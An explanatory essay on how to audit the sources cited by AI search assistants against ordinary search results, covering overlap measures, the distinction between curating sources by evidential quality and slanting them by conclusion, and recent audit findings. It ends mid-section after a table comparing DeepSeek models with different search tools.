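# When an AI assistant's departure from search results reflects good source selection rather than bias

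## What it means to compare an assistant's sources with a search baseline

AI assistants with web search answer a question in prose and cite web pages or papers in support. ChatGPT does this, and so do the AI Overviews Google places above its ordinary search results. The choice of sources matters a good deal on a disputed question, because a reader who trusts the answer has little reason to look for the pages the assistant left out. Researchers therefore audit the citations by putting the same question to an independent search and comparing the two sets of pages.

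The pages an assistant cites usually differ a lot from the search results. This can happen because the assistant leans towards one answer, or because it skips shop pages, copied articles and pages written mainly to rank well. The harder part of a source audit is working out which.

### How an assistant finds and cites sources

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes the usual steps. The system rewrites the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns candidate pages, a program called a reranker scores the candidates for relevance and credibility, and the model writes a cited answer from the selected passages.

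Every step can change which pages the assistant cites. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send a narrower query about one particular compound. Google's guide for website owners describes sending several related queries at once, a technique it calls query fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds may turn into separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention, none of which the user typed.

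Good source selection would most obviously happen in the reranker's credibility score, though a company could tune the same score to favour one side. The model leaves out more pages when it writes the answer. Systems visit pages that they never cite, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what the system retrieved. Sometimes the system retrieves nothing. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked a version of GPT-4o with an optional search tool for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. It got every one right without searching.

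### Building a baseline from outside

An auditor outside the company typically sees the question, the answer and its links, but not the full list of candidate pages or their scores. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, notes that nobody can tell from the product alone whether the platform's retrieval and citation layer selected the sources or the underlying model would have returned them anyway. The researchers ran a parallel audit through the companies' developer interfaces, which bypass the consumer product, but they call even that an imperfect approximation.

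The auditor can't see the candidate list, so she builds a stand-in for it. She picks a reference corpus, the body of documents from which she will draw sources for comparison, such as everything a web search engine has indexed or a database of medical papers. Then she runs an independent search over that corpus for the same question. The resulting list is the retrieval baseline.

There is no standard way to compare an assistant's sources with search results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, used Google's top ten results and compared websites rather than individual pages. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared individual pages and used only Google's first page of results, on the grounds that over 97% of clicks land there. Kirsten and colleagues used the top 100. Comparing websites makes the lists look more alike than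 comparing pages does, because two different articles from one newspaper count as a match. A short baseline also misses any of the assistant's sources that rank lower in the search results.

The choice of search engine matters too. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries, Google Search had less in common with Bing than with either of the Google AI products in the study. An auditor who used Bing as the baseline would have measured a different gap for the same assistant.

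### An invented example

In a made-up example, somebody asks an assistant whether a certain supplement prevents colds. An auditor runs an independent search and gets a baseline of 100 pages, of which 70 are favourable (they support the answer that the supplement works) and 30 are unfavourable. The assistant cites 10 pages, 3 favourable and 7 unfavourable.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Total | Favourable share |
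|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| Assistant's citations | 3 | 7 | 10 | 30% |

The stance mix of a set of sources is the share that supports each answer. The baseline's stance mix is 70 to 30, and the assistant's is 30 to 70. A deviation is any measured difference between the assistant's sources and the baseline. Here, the deviation in stance mix is 40 percentage points.

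Someone has to decide which pages are favourable, and that is harder than the table suggests. Kirsten and colleagues did something similar for a set of yes-or-no questions, labelling each of Google's top ten results as affirmative, negative or mixed. All ten had the same label for only 16% of the questions, so a baseline normally has pages on both sides. But they analysed titles, addresses and snippets rather than whole pages, and a snippet can easily misrepresent an article's position. The supplement example also leaves out the mixed category, which might be large in a real audit.

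Two ways of choosing sources could produce the 40-point gap. One is curation, which means selecting sources by evidential quality, whichever answer they support. Evidential quality is how much a source should move a careful reader towards the truth, given how it was produced. If most of the unfavourable pages report controlled trials and many of the favourable ones belong to shops that sell the supplement, an assistant that curates will cite mostly unfavourable pages. The other is slant, which means selecting sources by the answer they support, regardless of their evidential quality. An assistant slanted against supplements could cite the same ten pages. An assistant can also combine the two, for instance by screening out weak pages more strictly on one side than on the other.

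### Overlap measures

Auditors often report a deviation as a single number for how much the two lists have in common. The usual one is Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a search returns pages P, Q, R, S and T, and an assistant cites S, T and U, the lists share two of six distinct pages, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. Identical lists score 1 and lists with no shared pages score 0.

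A low Jaccard similarity may only mean that one list is longer than the other. In the supplement example, even if all ten of the assistant's pages came from the baseline, the similarity would be 10/100, or 0.10. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) deals with this by also reporting containment, which divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller list. Here containment would be 10/10, the highest possible value. An auditor comparing ten citations with a hundred baseline pages needs both numbers.

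Jaccard similarity also ignores order, which rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes into account. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced RBO for incomplete lists such as search results. It models a reader who goes down both lists together, one rank at a time, and after each rank either continues, with a fixed probability, or stops. RBO is the average, over all depths, of the share of pages the two lists have in common up to that depth, weighted by how likely the reader is to get that far. Agreement near the top therefore counts for most. The lists P, Q, R and R, Q, P have a Jaccard similarity of 1, but their RBO is lower because they have no page in common at the first rank and only half their pages in common through the second.

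Audits of search engines tend to set the probability that the imagined reader goes on to the next result at 0.9, so that the reader looks at ten ranks on average. Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because researchers compute RBO in more than one way. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) stops the sum at the end of the shorter list, so two identical lists of ten pages score about 0.65 instead of 1.

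Neither measure shows the direction of a gap. If the assistant in the example instead cited seven favourable pages and three unfavourable ones, again all from the baseline, the Jaccard similarity would still be 0.10, as it would if all ten pages were favourable. RBO has the same limitation because it is calculated only from the pages and their ranks. Houben's *Extending Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO) to Relevance Profiles* notes that two systems may return different documents with similar informational value, so a low score need not mean that readers learn anything different. Similarly, when Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, the links in AI Overviews had mostly changed, but the range of topics in the answers had stayed largely the same.

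Neither overlap nor stance mix explains why an assistant's sources differ from search results. Chen and colleagues had to sort the cited websites by type (company sites, independent media, social platforms) before they could begin to explain the low overlap they had measured. Stance mix is more useful for a question about bias because it at least shows the direction of the difference.

### What else could produce the gap

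For the supplement question there are at least six candidates:

- The assistant curated, and the better evidence happened to be mostly unfavourable.
- The assistant is slanted, and selected unfavourable pages because they were unfavourable.
- The assistant may not have access to some of the baseline pages. OpenAI tells website owners to admit its crawler if they want to be eligible for ChatGPT's search results, and Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, Nature and ScienceDirect among them, that Gemini never cited and that all block Google's AI crawler.
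- The assistant may favour its owner's sites, as AI Overviews seem to do with google.com and YouTube in the same study.
- The assistant searched with different words from the auditor's. Google says outright that fan-out lets its AI features show a wider and more diverse set of links than a classic web search, so some deviation is there by design.
- The result is chance.

Access, ownership and wording can all lower the overlap without changing the stance mix. They shift the mix only if the pages they add or remove lean one way. If the unfavourable pages were mostly on journal sites that block the assistant, the block would push its citations towards the favourable side, which is the opposite of the gap in the example. An auditor can often check for such an effect by removing the baseline pages the assistant can't reach and recomputing the mix. If the remaining pages are still 70% favourable,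 access explains none of the 40-point gap. The same test works for the owner's sites.

Search wording is harder to account for because it overlaps with curation and slant. An assistant that adds "randomized trial" to its query is selecting for quality before it sees any pages, while one that adds "debunked" is selecting for a particular answer. An auditor who can see the rewritten queries should run them herself. Otherwise, she can try several phrasings of the question to get some idea of how much the baseline changes with the wording.

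### Why one question shows little

Chance is the only candidate on the list that comes with a simple calculation. If somebody drew ten pages at random from a pool that is 70% favourable, the probability of getting three or fewer favourable ones would be the sum of the binomial terms from zero to three, which comes to 0.011, or about 1%. (The binomial treats each draw as independent. Drawing ten different pages from the hundred makes the result slightly rarer.)

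That is evidence only against pure luck. No assistant picks pages at random, and the 1% does not help distinguish curation from slant. It also makes the evidence look stronger than it is if the ten citations are not independent, for example because one narrow query returned several similar pages. An auditor who asks 200 such questions should expect about two gaps this large in this direction from luck alone, and could easily publish only those two. Ten citations also leave the size of the gap very uncertain. If three of the ten pages are favourable, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying favourable share runs from about 7% to 65%.

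An assistant's sources also vary between runs. Schulte and colleagues sent the same consumer questions to four assistants up to ten times each, and two runs within a day of each other typically shared only a third to two-fifths of their sources. Grossman and colleagues got steadier lists from AI Overviews with a different set of queries, so the amount of variation depends on the assistant and the question, and auditors have to measure it in each audit. Repeating the supplement question fifty times would account for this variation, but it would not show whether the assistant treats other questions the same way.

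She needs many questions for that. Chen and colleagues computed the overlap for each of 1,000 queries and averaged the results. To see whether differences between assistants were stable, they used a bootstrap, redrawing the set of queries at random 10,000 times and recomputing the averages each time. Treating each query as the unit is sensible because citations within one answer depend on each other.

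When comparing stance mix, the auditor must also keep the sign of each difference. If she subtracts the baseline's favourable share from the assistant's for each of many supplements and averages the results, random errors will mostly cancel and a consistent lean will remain. If she averages the sizes of the gaps without their signs, the errors won't cancel. With ten citations per question and baselines like the one in the example, an assistant that picked its pages at random would then show an average gap of about 11 points.

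## Representative sources and good evidence as two different standards

An auditor who compares an assistant's sources with a search baseline measures how representative those sources are, not how good their evidence is. A set of sources can do well on either standard and badly on the other.

### Defining the two standards

Representativeness is how closely a set of sources matches the make-up of the population it comes from. It only makes sense for a particular population and a particular feature. For stance mix, let p(a) be the share of the population that supports answer a, and s(a) the share of the set that does. A common measure of the distance between them is

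D = ½ Σ |s(a) − p(a)|

with the sum running over all the answers. D is 0 when the shares match and 1 when the set and the population support entirely different answers. In the supplement example it is ½(|0.3 − 0.7| + |0.7 − 0.3|) = 0.40, which is the 40-point gap again. If the assistant had cited seven favourable pages and three unfavourable ones, D would be 0 even if all ten came from the same website. Those pages would represent the baseline's stances and badly misrepresent its publishers.

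A likelihood ratio defines evidential quality more exactly. It is the probability of a source's report if the supplement works, divided by the probability of the same report if the supplement doesn't work.

A shop that sells the supplement would praise it in either case, so the ratio for its page is close to 1 and the page should hardly change anybody's mind. Now take a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. A positive result has a ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, and a reader who started at even odds should end up about 94% confident that the supplement works. A negative result has a ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which should take the same reader down to about 17%. (Real trials are often less reliable than these error rates suggest, for instance when participants can guess which pill they got.)

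The trial's design determines its error rates, so a reader can judge the design before she knows the result. The number of pages can matter very little, since seventy shop pages that each have a ratio of 1 have a combined ratio of 1.

A set of sources can meet one standard and fail the other. Seven shop pages and three unfavourable posts by anonymous forum users would match the baseline's stance mix exactly but contain almost no evidence. Ten well-run trials that all found no benefit would be strong evidence, even though their stance mix would differ from the baseline's by 70 points.

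### The argument from deviation to bias

Somebody who sees the 40-point gap and concludes that the assistant is biased is relying on an argument like this:

1. The baseline shows what is available on the question.
2. An unbiased selector's sources would match what is available.
3. The assistant's sources do not match the baseline.
4. So the assistant is biased.

The claim that the sources don't match is a measurement. It is true in the example, though ten citations leave the size of the gap uncertain. The other two premises have more serious problems.

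A baseline of search results shows only the sources a search engine has selected, in the order it ranked them. Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, explain that ranking software considers matching words along with signals such as a page's age, its authority and the number of links to it. Companies also tune the software using ratings from human assessors, and Google gives its assessors 168 pages of instructions. The baseline therefore partly reflects one company's opinion of what makes a good result.

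The auditor can't fix this by finding a neutral search engine. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023) argues that no search engine could be neutral, even one designed to rank by relevance alone. He imagines two pages for the query "hurricane". One explains in detail how hurricanes form, but its history section covers an obscure storm. The other barely explains how they form but covers Hurricane Katrina. Each is more relevant in one respect, and relevance itself doesn't determine how much each respect should count, so somebody has to choose the weights for other reasons. The searcher's purpose sometimes settles the matter, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose specific enough to do so.

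A search engine that added no values of its own might also be worse. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, quoted on the blog The Technium, says it "would merely replicate the underlying biases of the web itself", which he describes as heavily commercial and full of spam.

So the first premise should be only that the baseline shows what a particular search makes easy to find. That's still worth knowing, because it is roughly what the user would have seen without the assistant.

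The premise that an unbiased selector would match the baseline is harder to defend, partly because it doesn't specify which feature should match. In Phillips-Brown's example, a newspaper can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and chooses at random. If every candidate has the same chance, a Republican gets the interview two times in three, but if both parties have the same chance, each Democrat is twice as likely to get it as each Republican. The newspaper can't be neutral in both ways. Similarly, an assistant that gives every page an equal chance will favour publishers with many pages, and one that gives every publisher an equal chance will usually produce a different mix of stances.

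More importantly, matching is the right standard only for some jobs. Phillips-Brown defines bias relative to a system's aim, so a search engine is biased when values outside its aim affect the ranking. In December 2016, Google's top result for the query "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page that denied it. The page was relevant because it addressed the question. On Phillips-Brown's definition, demoting the page for being false is bias if the engine aims only at relevance, but not if it also aims at truth. Whether anyone should object to the demotion depends on which aim the engine ought to have.

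I think this is basically right, and it applies directly to assistants.

An assistant asked to show what people say online about a supplement should roughly match the mix of views on the web. But it has no reason to match that mix when asked whether the supplement prevents colds, unless the number of pages on each side is a good guide to the answer.

### Bias as departure from a norm

Researchers measured bias in search engines long before assistants cited sources, and they had to choose a norm to measure it against. In *Measuring search engine bias*, Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi (2005) defined bias as how far the web addresses an engine returns for a query deviate from an ideal or fair distribution. Nobody knows the ideal distribution, so they approximated it with the combined results of several search engines.

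Scoring a search engine's bias by comparing its results with those of a pool of engines avoids having to trust a single engine, but it measures conformity. If five engines put shop pages at the top and a sixth puts clinical trials there, the sixth will get the highest bias score. A fault that all six share won't show up. An auditor who compares an assistant with a search baseline has the same problem, usually with only one engine in the pool.

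Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separated the bias of the material a search engine starts with from the bias its ranking adds. They studied Twitter searches about the 2016 US presidential primaries and gave each tweet a score s for its author's apparent leaning, from −1 for Republican to +1 for Democratic. The input bias of a query q is the average score of all n tweets that match it:

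IB(q) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ

For the output, they took the average score of the top result, then of the top two, and so on down to rank r, and averaged those averages:

OB(q, r) = (1/r) Σ B(q, i)

Here B(q, i) is the average score of the first i results. In a list of five, the top result gets about 46% of the weight and the last gets 4%, because readers pay most attention to the top. Ranking bias is the difference:

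RB(q, r) = OB(q, r) − IB(q)

The team ran 25 queries every ten minutes for a week in December 2015 and collected more than 8.2 million matching tweets as the input. They also calculated what the ranking bias would have been if Twitter had put the most retweeted posts first.

| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias | Ranking bias if sorted by retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
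| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Most of the Democratic lean in the Sanders results was already in the tweets. For Bush, the ranking turned a slightly Democratic input into a clearly Republican output. Sorting by retweets, with no reference to party, would have moved the results even further in the same direction (last column), so the shift isn't necessarily evidence of political favouritism. Kulshrestha and colleagues concluded that popularity could explain much of the ranking bias, though probably not all of it.

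The same arithmetic works for the supplement. If favourable pages score +1, unfavourable ones score −1, and every page counts equally, the baseline averages +0.4 and the assistant's citations average −0.4. The assistant's selection shifted the average by −0.8, which is the 40-point gap on a scale twice as long. As with Bush, the calculation doesn't show why the assistant selected those pages, which could be because of trial quality or a dislike of supplements.

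On Twitter, a score of zero meant a balance between two parties, which is a reasonable reference point for an election. There is no reason to think that a balanced set of pages is the right one for a question about a supplement.

### Whether selection is a fault

Legal scholars and philosophers have argued about the norm itself. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Introna and Nissenbaum claimed that search engines systematically exclude certain sites and types of site, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They thought this conflicted with the values that had won the web its support, and they doubted that the market would correct it. According to Phillips-Brown, one of their concerns was that engines relied heavily on links to judge relevance. Dominant voices attract more links than minority ones, so engines overestimated the relevance of the dominant voices' pages.

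Eric Goldman replied in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006) that this kind of bias is beneficial. He described search engines as media companies that make editorial choices to satisfy their audiences, and skewed results as a consequence of doing this well. In a blog post about the essay, *Search Engine Bias Article* (2006), he complained that commentators who favor regulation want the law to impose their own idea of "good" results. Grimmelmann similarly argued in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* that search always involves guessing what different users want, while a regulator needs an objective standard.

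Both sides agree that search engines select. Introna and Nissenbaum judge the selection partly by its effect on websites and on the web as a public resource, while Goldman judges it by how well it serves users. Neither standard concerns the quality of evidence. Goldman's defence would justify an engine that shows supplement buyers the enthusiastic pages they enjoy reading, so it can't by itself show that an assistant's selection is sound. The problem with links is also a warning for anyone who defends an assistant's selection on grounds of quality, because a signal meant to pick out better pages can unintentionally push one group down.

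### The argument from good evidence

The defence of the assistant in the supplement example is roughly that someone who asks whether a supplement prevents colds needs good evidence, and shop pages and testimonials don't provide it. On this view, an assistant that skips them has done its job, and the resulting difference from the search results is not a sign of bias.

This is a better argument than the one from deviation, but it depends on somebody having judged the pages correctly. That might be a developer who wrote a credibility rule or the language model itself, and either could mark a page down for its conclusion and call the result a quality rating. The defence also applies only to weak pages. It doesn't justify skipping a good favourable trial, or dropping favourable testimonials while keeping unfavourable ones.

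Grimmelmann's later article "Speech Engines", which The Laboratorium's *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014) summarises, treats search engines as advisers to their users. He argues that preventing dishonesty is a proper basis for regulating them, but disagreement about the right results is not. An adviser can honestly rate a study too low, but it is dishonest to claim to rate studies by quality while actually rating them by their conclusions. Both can produce identical citations, and the honest mistake can mislead the reader just as badly.

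It helps to judge sources by criteria that someone on the other side could check. For example, a person who sells a supplement and a person who thinks it is useless can read the same paper and agree on whether the trial had a randomly chosen control group, but they have no similar way to check whether a page is "credible". Even a checkable criterion can favour one answer. An assistant that accepts only randomized trials may miss a rare side effect that takes ten years to appear, because few trials last that long.

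### Slavin's best-evidence synthesis

Researchers who review existing studies face the same choice between including all of them and including only the good ones. In the 1970s and 1980s, many used meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of separate studies, and often included weak studies along with strong ones. The education researcher Robert Slavin objected to this in 1986 and proposed "best-evidence synthesis."

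Robert Slavin based his method for reviewing research, best-evidence synthesis, on the legal principle that a court may disregard evidence it would otherwise have relied on if better evidence is available. A reviewer should set criteria for including studies, such as relevance to the question and a design that limits bias. She then calculates the size of the effect where possible and discusses the important studies individually, as a traditional review would. The standard for inclusion depends on which studies exist. If there are good randomized studies of a teaching method, the reviewer can leave out weaker ones. If there are none, she uses the best studies available and warns readers about their faults.

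For the supplement, this would mean that testimonials count as some evidence until somebody runs a decent trial. That seems more sensible than a fixed minimum standard, which would leave an assistant with nothing to cite on a question that nobody has studied well.

Gene Glass, who had introduced the term "meta-analysis", thought instead that reviewers should include weak studies, record their flaws, and check whether the flawed studies reached different results. Excluding them would throw away information if their results were similar, and readers would want to know the size of any difference. This is a good objection, but it works less well for web pages, because even a poorly controlled study contains some data, while a shop page may contain none.

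The other main objection is that the method gives the reviewer a lot of discretion. In 1987 Slavin reviewed research on mastery learning, in which pupils must show that they understand one unit before they start the next. He excluded studies shorter than four weeks and found essentially no benefit on standardized tests. Thomas Guskey, a supporter of mastery learning, replied that Slavin had chosen studies too subjectively. A short experiment is weak evidence about a school year, so a four-week minimum is easy to defend, but so are several others, and a reviewer who knows the literature may have a fair idea of which one will give the result she expects.

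### Four cases

The supplement is the easiest case. Suppose many web pages praise it but good trials find no benefit. An assistant that matched the baseline would cite seven favourable pages out of ten and mislead its user. The assistant in the example cites three. If those three are shop pages, the evidence suggests it should have departed further from the baseline.

One-sided citations are harder to defend when good studies disagree. Some careful studies find that a higher minimum wage causes job losses, and others find little or no loss. Suppose the sound studies split about evenly and an assistant cites nine that report losses and one that doesn't. Differences in quality can't explain that imbalance, because removing the weak studies would still leave good ones on both sides. Representativeness is a useful standard here if the citations are compared with the sound studies instead of with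 web pages. The match needn't be exact, since a study of a small increase in a rich city may be the most relevant one for a user who asks about that case. If the user asks whether the government *should* raise the minimum wage, part of the disagreement is about how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs, which ranking studies by quality can't settle.

Representativeness is the right standard for a question about what people believe. If someone asks how many people think the supplement prevents colds, the assistant needs a representative sample of people, and neither trials of the supplement nor a collection of web pages provides one. Kulshrestha and colleagues found that a random sample of tweets leaned towards the Democrats, with an average score of 0.30, so even a perfectly representative set of tweets would have been a poor guide to American voters. One good opinion poll would be better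 evidence than web pages or tweets because its sample represents the people in question.

Users don't always make clear whether they want evidence or other people's experiences. "What about this supplement for colds?" could be a request for either. Coghlan and colleagues contrast a search engine that acts as a "customer servant", answering the query exactly as typed, with one that acts as a "librarian" and tries to work out what the searcher wants. An auditor also has to guess what the user wanted before she can choose which standard to apply.

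The hardest case is an early scientific dispute in which the minority turns out to be right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian researchers, argued that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* was a major cause. They were right, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

A representative selection of medical papers from 1984 would have almost left out Marshall and Warren. Selecting papers by the quality of their evidence would have been better, because many of the studies that attributed ulcers to acid had never tested for the bacterium and so were weak evidence against it as a cause. That selection still wouldn't have firmly supported Marshall and Warren. They had found the bacterium in patients with ulcers, which left open whether it caused the ulcers or merely lived in damaged stomachs. The trials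 in which antibiotics prevented ulcers from recurring came later.

An assistant that selected sources well in 1984 would therefore have cited the new work and treated the question as open. An auditor should grade that selection against the evidence that existed when the assistant answered. If she graded it by what doctors know today, she would mark it down and give a higher score to an assistant that sided with every dissenter.

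## What audits have found about the sources AI assistants cite

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams compared the sources AI assistants cite with ordinary search results. All found large differences, but little sign that the assistants' sources were better. The clearest exception is GPT-5, whose sources appeared better in one fairly small study.

### How much the sources differ

In the biggest audit, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search products and two ordinary search engines, Google and Bing. Most of the queries were topics trending on Google and X, or questions that Google suggested about those topics, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora. Of all the websites that came up, 37% appeared only in the AI answers, 38% in both the AI answers and the ordinary results,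 and the remaining quarter only in the ordinary results. Comparing six AI products with only two search engines probably raises the 37% a bit. The AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 for the search engines, and Grok 3 cited none in 82% of its answers.

Overlap tends to be lower when measured question by question. On ranking questions such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones", Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's sources had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.04 with Google's top ten. Perplexity's had 0.15, and Claude and Gemini fell in between. GPT-4o cited no website from Google's top ten on more than half of the questions. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites AI Overviews cited were missing from the Google results they were compared with, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*.

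Grossman and colleagues collected results for 11,500 queries in December 2025, including real searches, product questions and debate questions. On the 7,439 queries where Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini all returned sources, the average Jaccard similarity with Google Search was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini. The two AI products overlapped even less with each other (0.11), although Google runs both. All three returned about nine sources per query, so differences in list length don't explain the low figures.

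The similarity also varied by type of question, ranging for AI Overviews from 0.08 on shopping keywords to 0.24 on debate questions. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues, who asked about consumer products, found so little overlap.

None of these figures measures source quality. TechSpot's *Researchers find AI search pulls from the internet's fringes* reports that the researchers it covered wanted new benchmarks that would. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one in *SourceBench*, which uses only 100 questions but grades the pages themselves.

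| Audit | Queries | AI systems tested | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936 | GPT-5 Instant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Perplexity Sonar, Google AI Mode, Copilot | First page of Google and of Bing |
| Grossman and colleagues | 11,500 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AI Overviews | First page of Google |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000, plus smaller sets | GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity Sonar Pro | Google's top ten |
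| Jin and colleagues | 100 | Eight assistants, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three search tools | Google's top five |

The models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones could easily select sources differently, especially if their developers have also changed the search system.

### How much search results vary anyway

Ordinary search engines also disagree with each other, so an average similarity of 0.16 or 0.18 is less unusual than it sounds. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries and found a rank-biased overlap of 0.14. On the full set of queries, Google Search's overlap was 0.23 with AI Overviews and 0.21 with Gemini. Few people would call Bing biased just because its results differ from Google's, so a gap of this size is weak evidence that an assistant is biased.

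Some of the gap is also noise. Grossman and colleagues ran the same 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same place and type of device:

| | Jaccard similarity between two runs | Rank-biased overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AI Overviews | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Gemini's sources vary a lot from one run to the next. But two Gemini runs share far more sources with each other than Gemini shares with Google Search, so chance can't explain most of the difference between Gemini and Google Search.

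Trivial edits to the query also changed the results. The team changed "what is" to "what's", shortened "United States" to "U.S.", or added a question mark. The results for the original and edited queries had a rank-biased overlap of only 0.49 for AI Overviews and 0.50 for Gemini. Google Search, which an auditor would use as the baseline, was steadier at 0.74 but still changed noticeably. She should run each query more than once on both the assistant and the search engine, and treat the agreement between repeats as the highest score an assistant could reasonably get.

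### Grading the pages themselves

Jin and colleagues took 20 questions from each of five sources: shopping queries, factual questions that need several steps, claims to check, debate questions and Quora posts. They collected 3,996 pages from eight assistants, three search tools sold to AI developers (Exa, Tavily and Gensee) and Google. A language model graded each page from 1 to 5 on relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, openness about the owner, openness about the author, the website's authority, and layout. The overall score, out of 100, gives the first three criteria 1.5 times the weight of the others.

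| System | Overall source score | Factual accuracy (out of 5) | Score on debate questions | Sources also in Google's first five pages | Correct HotpotQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 4.77 | 90.2 | 16% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.51 | 90.4 | 30% | 10.0% |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.43 | 85.4 | 28% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.21 | 82.6 | 28% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.22 | 79.4 | 37% | 9.3% |
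| Exa | 80.1 | 4.12 | 86.4 | 45% | – |
| Google Search | 79.9 | 4.22 | 85.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 4.13 | 81.4 | 21% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 4.10 | 81.1 | 24% | 8.3% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 4.08 | 82.5 | 40% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | 4.00 | 82.1 | 32% | 6.7% |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 4.07 | 83.6 | 55% | – |

GPT-5 had the best sources and shared the fewest with Google, while Tavily had the worst and shared the most. Jin and colleagues conclude from this that AI search is "actively discovering high-quality buried evidence".

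Departing from Google's results does not seem to guarantee better sources. All eight assistants took most of their sources from outside Google's first five pages, but only four scored higher than Google overall. Gemini 3 Pro had the second-lowest overlap with Google and scored slightly below it. Google ranked fourth out of twelve on factual accuracy, probably the closest of the eight criteria to evidential quality, but seventh overall, partly because it had the lowest score for freshness. On the debate questions, which are the most relevant to an audit of bias, GPT-5 and Grok were the only assistants that beat Google.

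The relationship between low overlap and quality is also weaker than the two extreme cases suggest. Eleven systems have both figures. If each gets one rank for how little it shares with Google and another for its overall score, the usual formula for rank correlation gives

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 104) / (11 × 120) ≈ 0.53

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. If overlap and quality had nothing to do with each other, a correlation at least this strong in one direction or the other would turn up about one time in ten. Without GPT-5 and Tavily, it falls to 0.13. The eleven systems aren't really independent either, since three of them are Gemini models and two come from OpenAI.

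A better test would compare, for each assistant, the grades of the cited pages that also appear in Google's results with the grades of those that don't. If the pages outside Google's results were consistently better, that would be direct evidence that departing from those results improves the sources.

### How far to trust the grades

Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, and Jin and colleagues used those same pages both to tune the language model and to check it. On average, the model's grades differed from the students' by 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. Random errors of this size mostly cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a consistent mistake, such as overrating pages that look professional, would not. Even a small one could affect the comparison with Google, because all but the top three systems in the table are within 0.23 points of it on factual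 accuracy.

The grading instructions give a page 4 out of 5 for factual accuracy if it agrees with the consensus and has secondary citations, and 2 if it contains "fringe theories". This is reasonable for checking a claim about geography, but on a disputed question it partly grades a page by its conclusion, so an assistant slanted towards the consensus would get a good score for its sources. This isn't a problem for most of Jin and colleagues' purposes, but it is for an auditor who wants to separate curation from slant.

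One of the five authors, Yiying Zhang, is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. That's a good reason to be cautious about Gensee's ranking, though it gives no obvious motive for favouring GPT-5. The team has since set up a SourceBench leaderboard, and it runs and grades new systems on hidden questions, which stops companies from tuning their products to the published questions but doesn't make the judge independent.

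### Changing the search tool and keeping the model

An assistant's sources depend on its search system as well as its language model. Jin and colleagues tried to separate their effects using DeepSeek's models, which have no web search of their own. They connected a chat model and a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering) to the best and worst search tools from the main test.

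| | With Tavily | With Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chat model | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 75.8 | 74.1 |

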